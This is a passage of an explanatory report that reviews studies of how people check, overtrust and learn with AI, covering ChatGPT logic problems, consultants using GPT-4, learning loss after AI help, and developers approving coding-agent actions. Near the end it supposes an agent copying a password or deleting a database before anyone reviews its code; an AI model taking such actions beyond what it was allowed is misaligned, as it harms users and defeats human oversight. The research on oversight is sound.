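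People therefore overrated their own ability, the AI and the finished work, which are the three things a user can be overconfident about. They expected to do well with ChatGPT before they had used it, and working through 20 problems without feedback did not correct that expectation. Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to which were right, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones.

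The second experiment included its own comparison group, and offered a small bonus for accurate self-estimates.

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Estimated score | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Average time taken | 25 minutes | 52 minutes |

ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 problems and estimates by 3.5, so the average overestimate hardly changed. People with ChatGPT had less room to overestimate, since the highest possible estimate was 20. But by this simple measure, the experiment shows that people remain overconfident with AI, not that AI makes them more overconfident. People using ChatGPT also took about twice as long.

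Uneven exclusions also weaken the comparison. Fernandes and colleagues excluded 43 of the 250 people without ChatGPT but only 5 of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. If the people who rushed had low scores, leaving them out made the benefit of ChatGPT look smaller than it was.

AI also changed who was overconfident. Without it, weak performers tend to overestimate themselves more than strong ones do, which is called the Dunning-Kruger effect. In a statistical model of the first experiment, this pattern disappeared among people who used ChatGPT. Strong performers overestimated themselves too, so skill at the task did little to prevent overconfidence.

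Participants who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more, with a correlation of 0.21. Each additional standard deviation of self-rated understanding went with roughly 0.8 more problems of overestimation, out of 20. Their actual scores were no better. Aalto University quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that AI literacy can be very technical without helping people use AI fruitfully. The correlation may also exist because people who overrate their scores also overrate their knowledge of AI. Ratings of practical skill with AI and of the ability to appraise it critically had no clear relationship with overestimation.

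In the first experiment, 59% of participants described relying heavily on ChatGPT, for example by pasting in each question and accepting the answer. They scored 13.0 on average, the same as the whole group. ChatGPT alone scored much higher than most people do, so accepting its answers unchecked was not obviously a bad strategy.

The 246 participants sent 11,944 messages, but only 3,074 remained after Fernandes and colleagues removed copies of the questions. That is about six messages for every ten problems, and some were greetings or instructions rather than attempts to check an answer. The researchers looked for themes in these messages, but their correlations between confidence, scores and AI literacy don't include how many follow-up messages each person sent. The correlations therefore can't show whether the more confident participants questioned ChatGPT less.

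### Steps missing from AI-written plans

Besides accepting a wrong answer, as in logic problems, a user can fail to notice that the AI has left something out, which Skitka called an omission error. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested for these mistakes by asking people to plan events such as a dinner party or a camping trip. Some participants saw a plan written by GPT-4 from which the researchers had removed important steps, such as sending invitations to the dinner party. Everyone with access to advice saw a warning that AI can make mistakes, and the most complete plan for each event won $10.

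In the first experiment, 200 people could choose whether to see the AI's plan, and they asked for it for 81% of events. People with more confidence in the AI were more likely to ask for its plan, and those with more confidence in themselves were less likely to. The missing step appeared in 15.2% of plans by people who had asked for advice and 30.5% of plans by people who had declined it. But people who declined advice may already have known more about planning events.

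The second experiment avoided this problem because the researchers randomly chose which of the 300 participants saw the AI's plans. They also removed three steps from each plan, more than in the first experiment.

| | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all the steps in a model plan | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| Share of the steps missing from the AI's plan | 24.7% | 17.9% |

Advice made plans more complete but also made people less likely to think of steps the advice left out. People who start with a long list may check only whether its items look sensible, without working out what a dinner party requires as they would have to from a blank page. The loss was much smaller than the gain, although a missing invitation could matter more than several extra details. GPT-4 also graded the plans, so the scores depend on how well it recognised each step.

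Colombatto and colleagues measured confidence before and after each event. After adjusting for earlier ratings, people who had seen the AI's plan were about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI. Participants were randomly assigned to see the plan or not, so seeing it must have caused the difference. However, people without advice could only imagine what the AI would have produced, so the two groups were not rating quite the same thing.

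The evidence about self-confidence is weaker. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised it, but average self-confidence after the task was the same with or without advice. Advice weakened the link between people's ratings before and after the task. Compared with people who had no advice, those who began unsure of themselves ended up somewhat more confident, and those who began sure ended up somewhat less so. Neither kind of confidence was clearly different when participants later planned another event without AI.

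The second experiment measured confidence before people saw the advice, so it can also show whether confident people missed more steps. People with more confidence in the AI were no less likely to include the missing steps. People with more confidence in themselves included more of them, by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of self-confidence, whether or not they had advice. They may have been better at planning events.

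Adding a missing step is an imperfect sign that a participant checked the AI's plan. Someone could compare the plan carefully with their own experience and still forget the invitations, or include them without having read the plan. Few people in any condition included the missing steps, which also makes it hard to detect differences between confident and unconfident people.

### Whether overconfidence causes less checking

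Using AI raises confidence, as the experiments with planted errors also found. Whether it raises overconfidence depends on how much accuracy improves. When people used ChatGPT on the logic problems, their estimated and actual scores both rose. When the advice is usually wrong, confidence rises while accuracy falls.

Poorly calibrated people also gain less from AI, at least when it gives them a prediction to combine with their own judgement. The best evidence comes from the photograph experiment, but it concerns people who overrate themselves and therefore ignore good advice. The closest equivalent for generative AI is the event-planning experiment, where advice improved the completeness of plans by about the same amount regardless of people's initial confidence in themselves or the AI. With 300 participants, that experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured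 how confident people were, but not whether their confidence was justified.

None of these experiments shows that overconfidence causes people to check less. Caplin and colleagues measured overconfidence on photographs that people judged without AI, but gave them almost no way to check the AI's predictions on the other photographs. Agarwal and colleagues recorded searches, but their comparison of people who did and did not use outside sources cannot separate cause from effect. Fernandes and colleagues measured how far people overrated the AI, but did not relate this to whether people questioned its answers.

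Agarwal and colleagues show that people can search less when an AI appears certain. A user who wrongly believes that a chatbot is nearly always right might also search less. But the participants saw percentages that matched the AI's actual record, so most of the searches they skipped were of little value. An overconfident chatbot user would also skip searches that were worth making, and the loss could be much larger than the 0.1 points in the experiment.

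## Trials of realistic work and study

Most of the experiments described so far asked people with little at stake for short answers. Professionals who put their names to a report might check AI output more carefully. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) on tasks that resembled their usual assignments.

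The trial took place in 2023 and used GPT-4, then the most capable model. The researchers assigned 385 consultants to a creative project and 373 to a business problem. Everyone first did a similar task without AI. The researchers then randomly divided the people on each task into three groups. The first worked without AI, the second had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. Honest effort counted towards the consultants' annual bonuses, and supervisors learned who performed in the top fifth.

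Dell'Acqua and colleagues use the term "jagged technological frontier" for the uneven boundary between tasks AI does well and tasks it does badly. Two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides of this boundary. The researchers tested tasks in advance so that GPT-4 would do well on the creative project and get the business problem wrong.

### Where GPT-4 helped the consultants

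For the creative project, consultants had 90 minutes to invent a shoe for a neglected market and plan its launch. The work had 18 steps, including listing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release.

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, from 1 to 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last step | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

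GPT-4 raised quality by 30% on its own and by 34% with the overview. Consultants also worked faster and finished more of the steps.

The consultants who changed GPT-4's draft least tended to get the best marks on this project, so someone who submitted it unchecked would have done well. BCG's own account of the trial, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), reports that consultants ranked about 17 percentile points lower for quality for every 10% by which their submissions diverged from the draft.

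That is only a correlation, and weaker writers may have edited more. The marking may also have favoured polished text. Graders rated creativity, analysis, writing or persuasiveness, depending on the question, but were not told to look up factual claims. If GPT-4's output included a made-up claim about the footwear market and a consultant kept it, the score might not have fallen.

### The case that GPT-4 got wrong

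The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of a fictitious clothing company on which of its three brands to invest in. They had a spreadsheet of financial results and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the figures alone did. BCG adapted the case from ones it uses in job interviews, and the researchers made it complex enough that GPT-4's first answer would be wrong. Consultants could reach the right answer by reading the material themselves or by guiding GPT-4 through it carefully.

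| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the advice, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, 65% of consultants chose the right brand, about 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without AI.

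Candelon and colleagues report that the group with the overview did worst, even though its roughly 30-minute training included an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning and a warning against relying heavily on it for this kind of problem. They wonder whether the training made consultants overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4.

That result would fit the claim that overconfident users check less, but the researchers did not measure confidence. People may instead have learned from the overview to hand over more of the task. On the creative project, the overview led them to keep more of GPT-4's text. The 10.6-point difference between the two AI groups also narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so it could be due to chance.

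Skill gave consultants only limited protection. Among those who had done best on the first task, GPT-4 reduced the share of right answers by 17%, compared with 23% for consultants as a whole. Results from other trials differ on which users lose most. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a study of law exams in which AI greatly helped the weakest students while the strongest did worse, and a trial with small businesses in Kenya in which AI advice helped strong performers and harmed weak ones. Bad advice can do more damage to strong performers because they would get more answers right without it, but weak performers may be less able to recognise it.

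### Whether overreliance explains the consultants' mistakes

Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) calls overreliance "the mechanism of failure" in the brand case. That is very likely true if overreliance means only that people accepted wrong output. The case led GPT-4 to a wrong answer, and consultants randomly given access to GPT-4 made more mistakes than those without it. Many of those with access also told the researchers informally that they found its reasoning very convincing.

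The two AI groups gave 85 wrong answers between them. At the error rate of the group without AI, they would have given about 38, so GPT-4 accounts for roughly 47 of the 85. Attributing every mistake to GPT-4 would overstate the harm it did by about four-fifths.

The evidence that consultants failed to check GPT-4's answer is weaker. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report how long people spent and which brand they chose, but not how many read the interviews closely or questioned the answer. People with GPT-4 finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner. They may have checked less, or they may have saved time by having GPT-4 draft the required note of at least 500 words, which it can do in seconds. A consultant could also have read every interview and still abandoned a correct view because GPT-4's argument was persuasive. The figures on copied text come from the creative project, so they don't show how carefully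 people checked here.

GPT-4 also made wrong advice more convincing to other people. Graders who did not know the right answer rated how coherent and persuasive each note was. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3 out of 10, and those with GPT-4 scored 1.4 to 1.8 points higher after statistical adjustment, or about 7. Correct notes written without AI averaged 6.0. A manager who judged the notes by how well they were argued would therefore tend to prefer wrong advice written with GPT-4 to correct advice written without it. These figures are rough because only 20 people without AI chose the wrong brand.

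The break-even formula puts the loss of accuracy in context. Suppose, as the best possible case, that everyone with GPT-4 would choose correctly whenever its answer was right. The AI accuracy at which access neither helps nor harms would be

*r** = (84.5 − 65.2) / (100 − 65.2) = 0.55.

GPT-4 would therefore have to be right on more than 55% of cases like this one to make consultants more accurate. The threshold was 36% in Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, where people did much worse without AI.

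The trial can't show how often GPT-4 would have been right on such cases, because it included only one and the researchers chose it to mislead. The 19-point drop applies only to this difficult task, and AI's average effect on consulting work could be quite different. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that a new model can bring a task like this within AI's abilities.

### Staff at a central bank

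In a smaller trial, AI improved one kind of office work and worsened another, though the researchers had not set out to mislead it. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context*, studied 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose either to answer questions about an insurer's financial report or to analyse a large set of insurance data. The researchers then gave some of them, chosen at random, an application that ran on GPT-4o.

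| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents: average quality, from 0 to 4 | 1.89 | 2.21 |
| Documents: average time | 50 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Data: average score out of 40 | 36.5 | 32.3 |
| Data: average time | 32.5 minutes | 33.5 minutes |

With AI, quality rose by 17% on the documents task and fell by 12% on the data task. On the documents task, AI helped most when one section of the report contained the whole answer, and less when people had to gather information from several places.

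Part of the gain on documents may come from longer answers. Participants could answer two of the questions with only "yes" or "no", which scored at most 1 out of 4. Of the people without AI, 35% did so on one question and 25% on the other. Fewer than 5% of people with AI did, because the application usually supplied more detail. People without AI might have done much better if the instructions had asked them to explain their answers.

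The data task attracted staff who already worked with data. Without AI they scored 91% of the available marks, so AI could lower their scores much more than it could raise them, as in the brand case. But uncaught errors may not explain the whole loss. People without AI had the data in Excel with ready-made summary tables, while those with AI used a web application, so the groups differed in their tools as well as in whether they had AI.

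In a survey after the trial, 33% of respondents who had used the AI said they took its responses directly as their final answers. Another 50% said they combined the responses with their own knowledge. Only 51 of the 175 people who received the survey replied, and some of them had worked without AI, so the 33% represents fewer than 17 people.

Participants who used a response unchanged may still have checked it. Participants told Fitzpatrick and colleagues that they had compared the AI's responses with their own reading of the document, and someone who did that might reasonably submit a correct response as it stood. The 33% covers both tasks, and the survey results do not show whether those who used responses unchanged scored lower than the others.

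### Solving problems after the AI is gone

A user can accept only correct answers and still be worse off later. If a pupil copies twelve correct solutions from a chatbot, each decision counts as appropriate reliance because the chatbot was right. But the pupil, having had no practice, may be unable to solve the thirteenth problem alone.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested for this kind of loss in 1,222 online participants. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given GPT-5 each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed GPT-5 without warning and asked everyone to solve three more problems alone.

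The second experiment repeated the first with a short test at the start, and the third used reading questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. Participants could skip any problem and received the same pay whatever they did. The instructions for the fraction problems also said that wrong answers carried no penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore treat skipping as a sign of giving up. The table shows results on the last three problems, for which nobody had AI.

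| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had just used AI solved fewer problems than people who had never had it. They also skipped more, although the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. If they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain a little over half of the gap in problems solved.

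The first experiment probably overstates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak solvers in the AI group could reach three with GPT-5's help. This rule and an attention check removed 3% of the AI group and 25% of the other group. If everyone excluded would have scored zero on the final problems, including them would have brought both groups' averages to about 55% and eliminated the 16-point difference.

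The second experiment solved this problem by excluding people based on their scores on the opening test, which they took before anyone had AI. This removed about 12% of each group, and the loss fell to six points, the most trustworthy figure for fractions. That loss was measured within a few minutes of the AI being taken away, so it might fade by the next day or grow with months of use.

Uncaught errors can't explain the loss on fractions, because GPT-5 had the right solutions. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. If so, AI could leave people with a poorer idea of their own ability, but the experiments did not measure confidence.

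### Whether asking for answers causes the loss

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group how they had mainly used it.

| Main use of AI | Share of the AI group | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% |
| *Never had AI* | – | 77% |

The loss appears only among people who asked for answers, which suggests that heavy reliance caused it, but people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did 12 points better than the group that never had it, so they must have been more able or more motivated to begin with. People who asked for answers may likewise have been less able or less motivated than average. The groups had similar scores on the opening test, but that test had only three easy problems and could easily have missed such differences.

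A rough calculation suggests that selection explains only a small part of the pattern. It assumes that AI had no effect on people who used it for hints or not at all. Because random assignment made the whole AI group similar to the group that never had AI, those who asked for answers would then have solved about 75% of the final problems without AI. They actually solved 65%, a loss of about ten points. Their score was twelve points below that of the group that never had AI. The estimated loss from asking for answers would be larger if hints helped people learn and smaller if hints also did harm.

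*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. The 132 participants used clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes with or without optional help, and then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right. On request, it revealed the position of one object to some people and the positions of three objects to others. A request reduced the score for a solved puzzle by a fifth of a point, so people had a reason to try alone first.

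Wu and colleagues matched 24 people who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles with people who had done equally well at the start but never asked for help. In the final round, the heavy users placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle. Their matches placed 4.99 correctly and took 78 seconds. Lighter users did about as well as their own matches.

This comparison has the same weakness as the one for fractions. Someone who began to struggle or lose interest during the 20 minutes would have asked for more help, and would probably have done worse afterwards even without that help. Matching people on eight minutes of earlier work can't rule that out.

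The random groups are a fairer test, and their results don't suggest that more help does more harm. People who could see three positions worked faster and more accurately with the AI, and once it was gone they did no worse on average than the group without AI. People who could see only one position gained little while they had the AI and did somewhat worse later, although that difference could be due to chance. With about 45 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss.

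The average may also hide differences between people. Wu and colleagues measured performance in the final round as correct positions per minute. Among people who started with low scores, those who had been able to see three positions scored 2.63, compared with 3.36 for those without AI. Among people with high starting scores, those who had been able to see three positions scored 5.19, compared with 4.82 for those without AI. Stronger participants tended to work alone for longer before asking for help.

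The weaker participants also rated their own ability more highly when they had AI. Some may have mistaken the AI's help for their own skill and seen less need to practise. Overconfidence could therefore reduce the benefit of AI even if users caught every error, but the experiment can't show that the higher ratings caused the weaker learning. Each of these subgroups had only about twenty people.

### Students who learned more with AI

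AI can also leave people better off after they stop using it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing. The students had up to 35 minutes to read about the topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Roughly half, chosen at random, were allowed to use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, and 68% of that group did.

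Everyone then took a short test without AI or notes, and almost all returned about a week later for another test and essay, again without help. On the first test, students who had no AI access during the session scored 56.3%, and those who had access scored 6.7 percentage points higher. That difference is 0.27 standard deviations, or about a quarter of what students without access learned during the session. About a week later, the advantage was still 5.1 points.

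AI access also led to more rule-breaking on the first test. Contractor and Reyes calculate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. The group with AI access still had an advantage a week later, which is further evidence that most of the gain was real learning.

AI access made little difference to the quality of students' first essays, although a detector classed nearly twice the share of text as AI-written. When students wrote essays alone a week later, those who had previously had AI access wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question. They had spent 12% less of the learning session on writing and 10% more on reading and searching for information, so AI seems to have freed time for study.

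AI access raised the students' test scores but barely affected how much they thought they knew. On a scale from 0 to 10, students without AI rated their knowledge of the topic at about 1.6 before the session and 4.8 after it, and AI access changed that increase by only 0.02 points. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, by contrast, confidence rose faster than accuracy. The results may differ because the students rated their own knowledge, while the puzzle-solvers rated answers that the chatbot had helped to produce.

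How students used AI seems to have mattered here too. Contractor and Reyes read the ChatGPT conversations and classified 49% of users as working with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain concepts, and 32% as having it do the work for them. Those who worked with it still had higher test scores a week later. Those who had it do the work wrote better essays at first, but the advantage was gone by the second essay. This group had only about two dozen students, and they too had chosen how to use the AI.

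Several differences between the trials could explain why the students gained and the people solving fractions lost. The students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a lottery with $100 prizes. Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat rate and removed the AI without warning. The tasks also differed, because a clear explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but people get better at fractions mainly by doing them. In the fraction experiment, 61% of people with AI used it mainly to get answers, while the students used it most often for explanations.

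Contractor and Reyes compare their result with 22 other estimates from 13 randomized experiments on learning with AI. The average effect is a gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but the results vary widely. High-school students who practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on an exam taken without it. An AI tutor that drew on the course textbook raised exam performance by 0.34 standard deviations. Losses were more common where AI could do the practice for the learner.

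In one of those experiments, students with guided AI study did better than students with unguided access. This is stronger evidence that how students use AI affects learning than any comparison between people who chose to use it differently. It still doesn't isolate the effect of reliance, because guidance may also have helped students plan their work or ask better questions.

The evidence from working professionals is thinner. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant and scored substantially worse on a later test without the assistant. They also cite signs of declining skill among doctors who had routinely used AI during endoscopies. That study was observational, so something other than AI use may have caused the decline.

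### Lost practice and uncaught errors

Lost practice and uncaught errors call for different remedies. A consultant can catch a wrong answer by comparing GPT-4's recommendation with the interview notes. A pupil can also catch errors by checking every fraction against an answer key, but learns very little that way. To keep in practice, the pupil has to attempt the problem before looking at the AI's answer, which takes longer but is worth doing even if the AI is always right.

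Overreliance would disappear if AI stopped making mistakes, but more people could lose practice because they would have less reason to do things themselves.

The benefit formula covers only tasks that people do with AI. Suppose access improves accuracy by *B* points on each of *n* tasks, then reduces it by *D* points on each of *m* later tasks done without AI. The net benefit is *nB* − *mD*. If AI raised accuracy by 10 points on each of 11 fraction problems and lowered it by 6 points on each later problem done without AI, as in the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, the gain would be gone after about 18 later problems, provided the loss lasted that long. A pupil with an exam next month might reach that point, while an accountant who always has the software may never do so. A trial that ended when the AI was switched off would miss the pupil's later loss and record only a benefit.

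Lost practice could also eventually make uncaught errors more common. Someone who rarely works with fractions may not notice when an AI gets one wrong, which would lower *d*, the chance that a check catches an error. These trials did not test this, because participants were asked to do new work alone and never to find mistakes in the AI's work.

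## Surveys and records of how people check in ordinary use

Unlike participants in a trial, ordinary users choose their own assistant and task, and they can check an answer with a search engine, a colleague or a textbook, or not check it at all. Researchers know about these habits mainly from asking people, though coding platforms and chatbot companies also keep some records.

### What the American public reports

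Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The sample matched the population on age, gender, race, region and income. The team came from Google, which makes generative AI products, and the Ad Council Research Institute.

In the survey, 70% of respondents said AI makes mistakes at least sometimes and only 2% said it never does, with little difference between users and non-users. Knowing how often it makes them is more useful, because that determines whether a check is worthwhile. Some respondents asked for this information, including one who wanted to know "how frequently AI is wrong".

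Researchers sorted the 890 usable answers to an open question about whether, why and how people check the results they get from AI.

| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Always check | 117 | 13% |
| "Yes", without saying how often | 250 | 28% |
| Other answers that meant at least sometimes | 302 | 34% |
| Rarely or never check | 216 | 24% |

The first three rows add up to the survey's main finding on checking, that 75% check at least some of the time. This percentage is based on the people who gave a usable answer, not all 1,503 respondents.

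People said they checked because they distrusted AI, had caught it making mistakes, or would be embarrassed to pass on something false. Those who didn't check said they used AI only for unimportant things, trusted it, or felt that checking defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Some had checked at first and stopped as they came to trust the results.

About a quarter (226 people) mentioned comparing the output with another source, usually through a search engine or website. Others reread it for relevance, grammar or tone, which would not reveal a plausible but false date.

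Another 99 people said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. If an AI makes ten mistakes and three of them look odd, someone who checks only odd-looking answers will catch at most three, but can truthfully say that they check. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit fails when the remaining errors are hard to spot.

### Confidence and critical thinking at work

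*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) comes close to relating checking to confidence, which the public survey did not do. It covers 319 knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of handling information, who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had done with it, which gave 936 usable examples.

For each task, participants said whether they had done any critical thinking, and they reported doing so for 59% of the tasks. They also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, in their own ability to do it without AI, and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output.

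Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a "yes" change with each rating when the other ratings stay the same. The last column shows the results as probabilities for a task that would otherwise have a 60% chance of a "yes".

| One more point of confidence in | Coefficient | Change in the odds | New chance of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | −0.69 | Halved | 43% |
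| One's own ability to do the task | +0.26 | Up 30% | 66% |
| One's own ability to evaluate the output | +0.31 | Up 36% | 67% |

The result for confidence in the AI is statistically strong, while the other two barely reach the usual threshold for significance after correcting for the number of tests. General trust in AI made no difference once the regression included confidence about the particular task. Researchers who asked only whether people trust AI could therefore miss the relationship.

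Participants also counted activities other than checking as critical thinking, including setting a goal, rewording a prompt and adjusting the tone of an email. In written answers, 114 of the 319 participants described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 described opening the sources the AI had cited.

### Why the association does not show cause

The same pattern could arise even if confidence had no effect on critical thinking. Suppose people do 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and are confident in the AI on 80 of the easy tasks and 20 of the hard ones. They think critically about 40% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, however confident they are. They would then report critical thinking on 48% of the tasks where they were confident in the AI and 72% of the tasks where they weren't. Lee and colleagues adjusted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information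 or getting advice, but not for how difficult or important it was.

Checking could also lower workers' confidence in the AI, because those who check may find mistakes that others miss. Participants rated their confidence after the task, so their ratings may partly reflect what they found when checking.

Another weakness is that participants had to recall their own thinking. The researchers first showed them examples of critical thinking, such as verifying the accuracy of code, which helped them understand the question but may also have encouraged them to say they had done it. Nobody tested whether the AI could do the tasks, so a high rating could reflect justified confidence rather than overconfidence.

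The participants' explanations offer some support for a causal link. When they explained why they had not thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 mentioned trivial tasks and 44 mentioned lack of time. Another 58 said the output was difficult to inspect, often because they didn't know the subject. People can be wrong about why they do things, but these answers suggest that confidence in AI is one of several reasons participants didn't think critically.

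Some of the other reasons have little to do with confidence. A sales representative said he had little time to think about the output because he had to meet a daily quota or risk losing his job. A participant who used ChatGPT for marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team, which is sensible if those colleagues do it.

### Checks by scientific programmers

For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty asked about checks in more detail. In the summer of 2025, researchers who write code, most of them at American universities, described one recent task they had used AI for and how they decided the result was acceptable. The table shows the main checks in the 506 accounts that were clear enough to classify. An account could include more than one check.

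| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 53% |
| Inspected its output | 23% |
| Read the code | 19% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16% |
| Consulted documentation or published work | 9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 8% |
| Used automated tests | 3% |
| Asked another person to review it | 2% |

Running a program shows that it doesn't crash, but it may still drop a tenth of the data. Whether such a check is enough depends on the task. Looking at a chart can confirm that its bars are the right colour, but it is a poor way to check the calculations behind them. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish checks that stay within the exchange between user and AI from those that use independent evidence, such as a known result or a calculation by hand. Most of the common checks stayed within the exchange.

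The survey used the same three confidence questions as Lee and colleagues. People who were more confident in their evaluation of the AI's code did not report more checks or clearly different ones. This confidence correlated more closely with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). Some may have felt sure the code was right because they trusted the AI rather than because they had tested it.

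This differs from Lee and colleagues' finding that confidence in evaluation was associated with more critical thinking. The study could have missed a real relationship because short written accounts are a crude measure. Someone who wrote "I ran it" may also have compared the output with what they expected. The accounts also predate the wide use of agents that run and test their own code.

### Trust in unchecked summaries

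A tool can require users to approve its work without making them examine it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built CoSLR, an AI system that helps researchers find papers and write a literature review. It pauses until the user approves the search, then the choice of papers, then the final report, but each approval takes only a single confirmation.

After about 15 minutes with CoSLR, 63 people rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking". Twenty-two (35%) chose 4 or 5 out of 5, while 19 chose 1 or 2. People who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust it more.

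The question measured an attitude, and Islam and colleagues warn against taking a high rating as evidence that someone would skip a check. Some participants may have taken "additional" to mean checks beyond the three that the tool already required. The researchers also did not measure how accurate the summaries were, so the 22 people may have been right to trust them.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

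The user of a coding agent has to check both the code it writes and any requests it makes along the way for permission to run commands, open files or connect to the internet. Careful review of the finished code will not reveal that the agent has already copied a password or deleted a database.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they review the code that agents write and approve the actions that agents take (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. This difference could be due to chance.

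The 61% figure is high partly because it includes developers who often approved just one type of action without close review. For individual types, the share of all developers who did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can also be reasonable.

Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who give agents more freedom may run into more problems, so the difference doesn't show that knowing about the risks makes people careless.

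Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Developers who don't expect to have time to fix a problem have less reason to look for it.

Records of actual reviews don't depend on people remembering how they checked. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. Their 11,429 reviews covered about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier part of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later part. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in reviewers' earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

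Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were probably becoming less attentive, rather than only learning that the agents deserved more trust. They argue that a reviewer who had only come to trust the agents more would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly. Under the checking rule, though, a sensible reviewer might also inspect less as errors became rarer, and better code would give reviewers less to comment on.

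Approval of code written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' submissions stayed about the same size, so a change in size doesn't explain the rise in their approvals. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is some evidence against the idea that the agents were simply improving. But each reviewer's experience grew over time, so the two are hard to separate. The records don't measure how many bugs the reviewers let through, so they can't show whether the extra approvals were mistakes.

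The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically approve all of its actions in about 20% of sessions, and that people give it more autonomy as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that experienced users also interrupt it more often. Some may now supervise the agent's work generally instead of approving each step, and a count of approvals would not include that supervision.

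### Less questioning of finished-looking work

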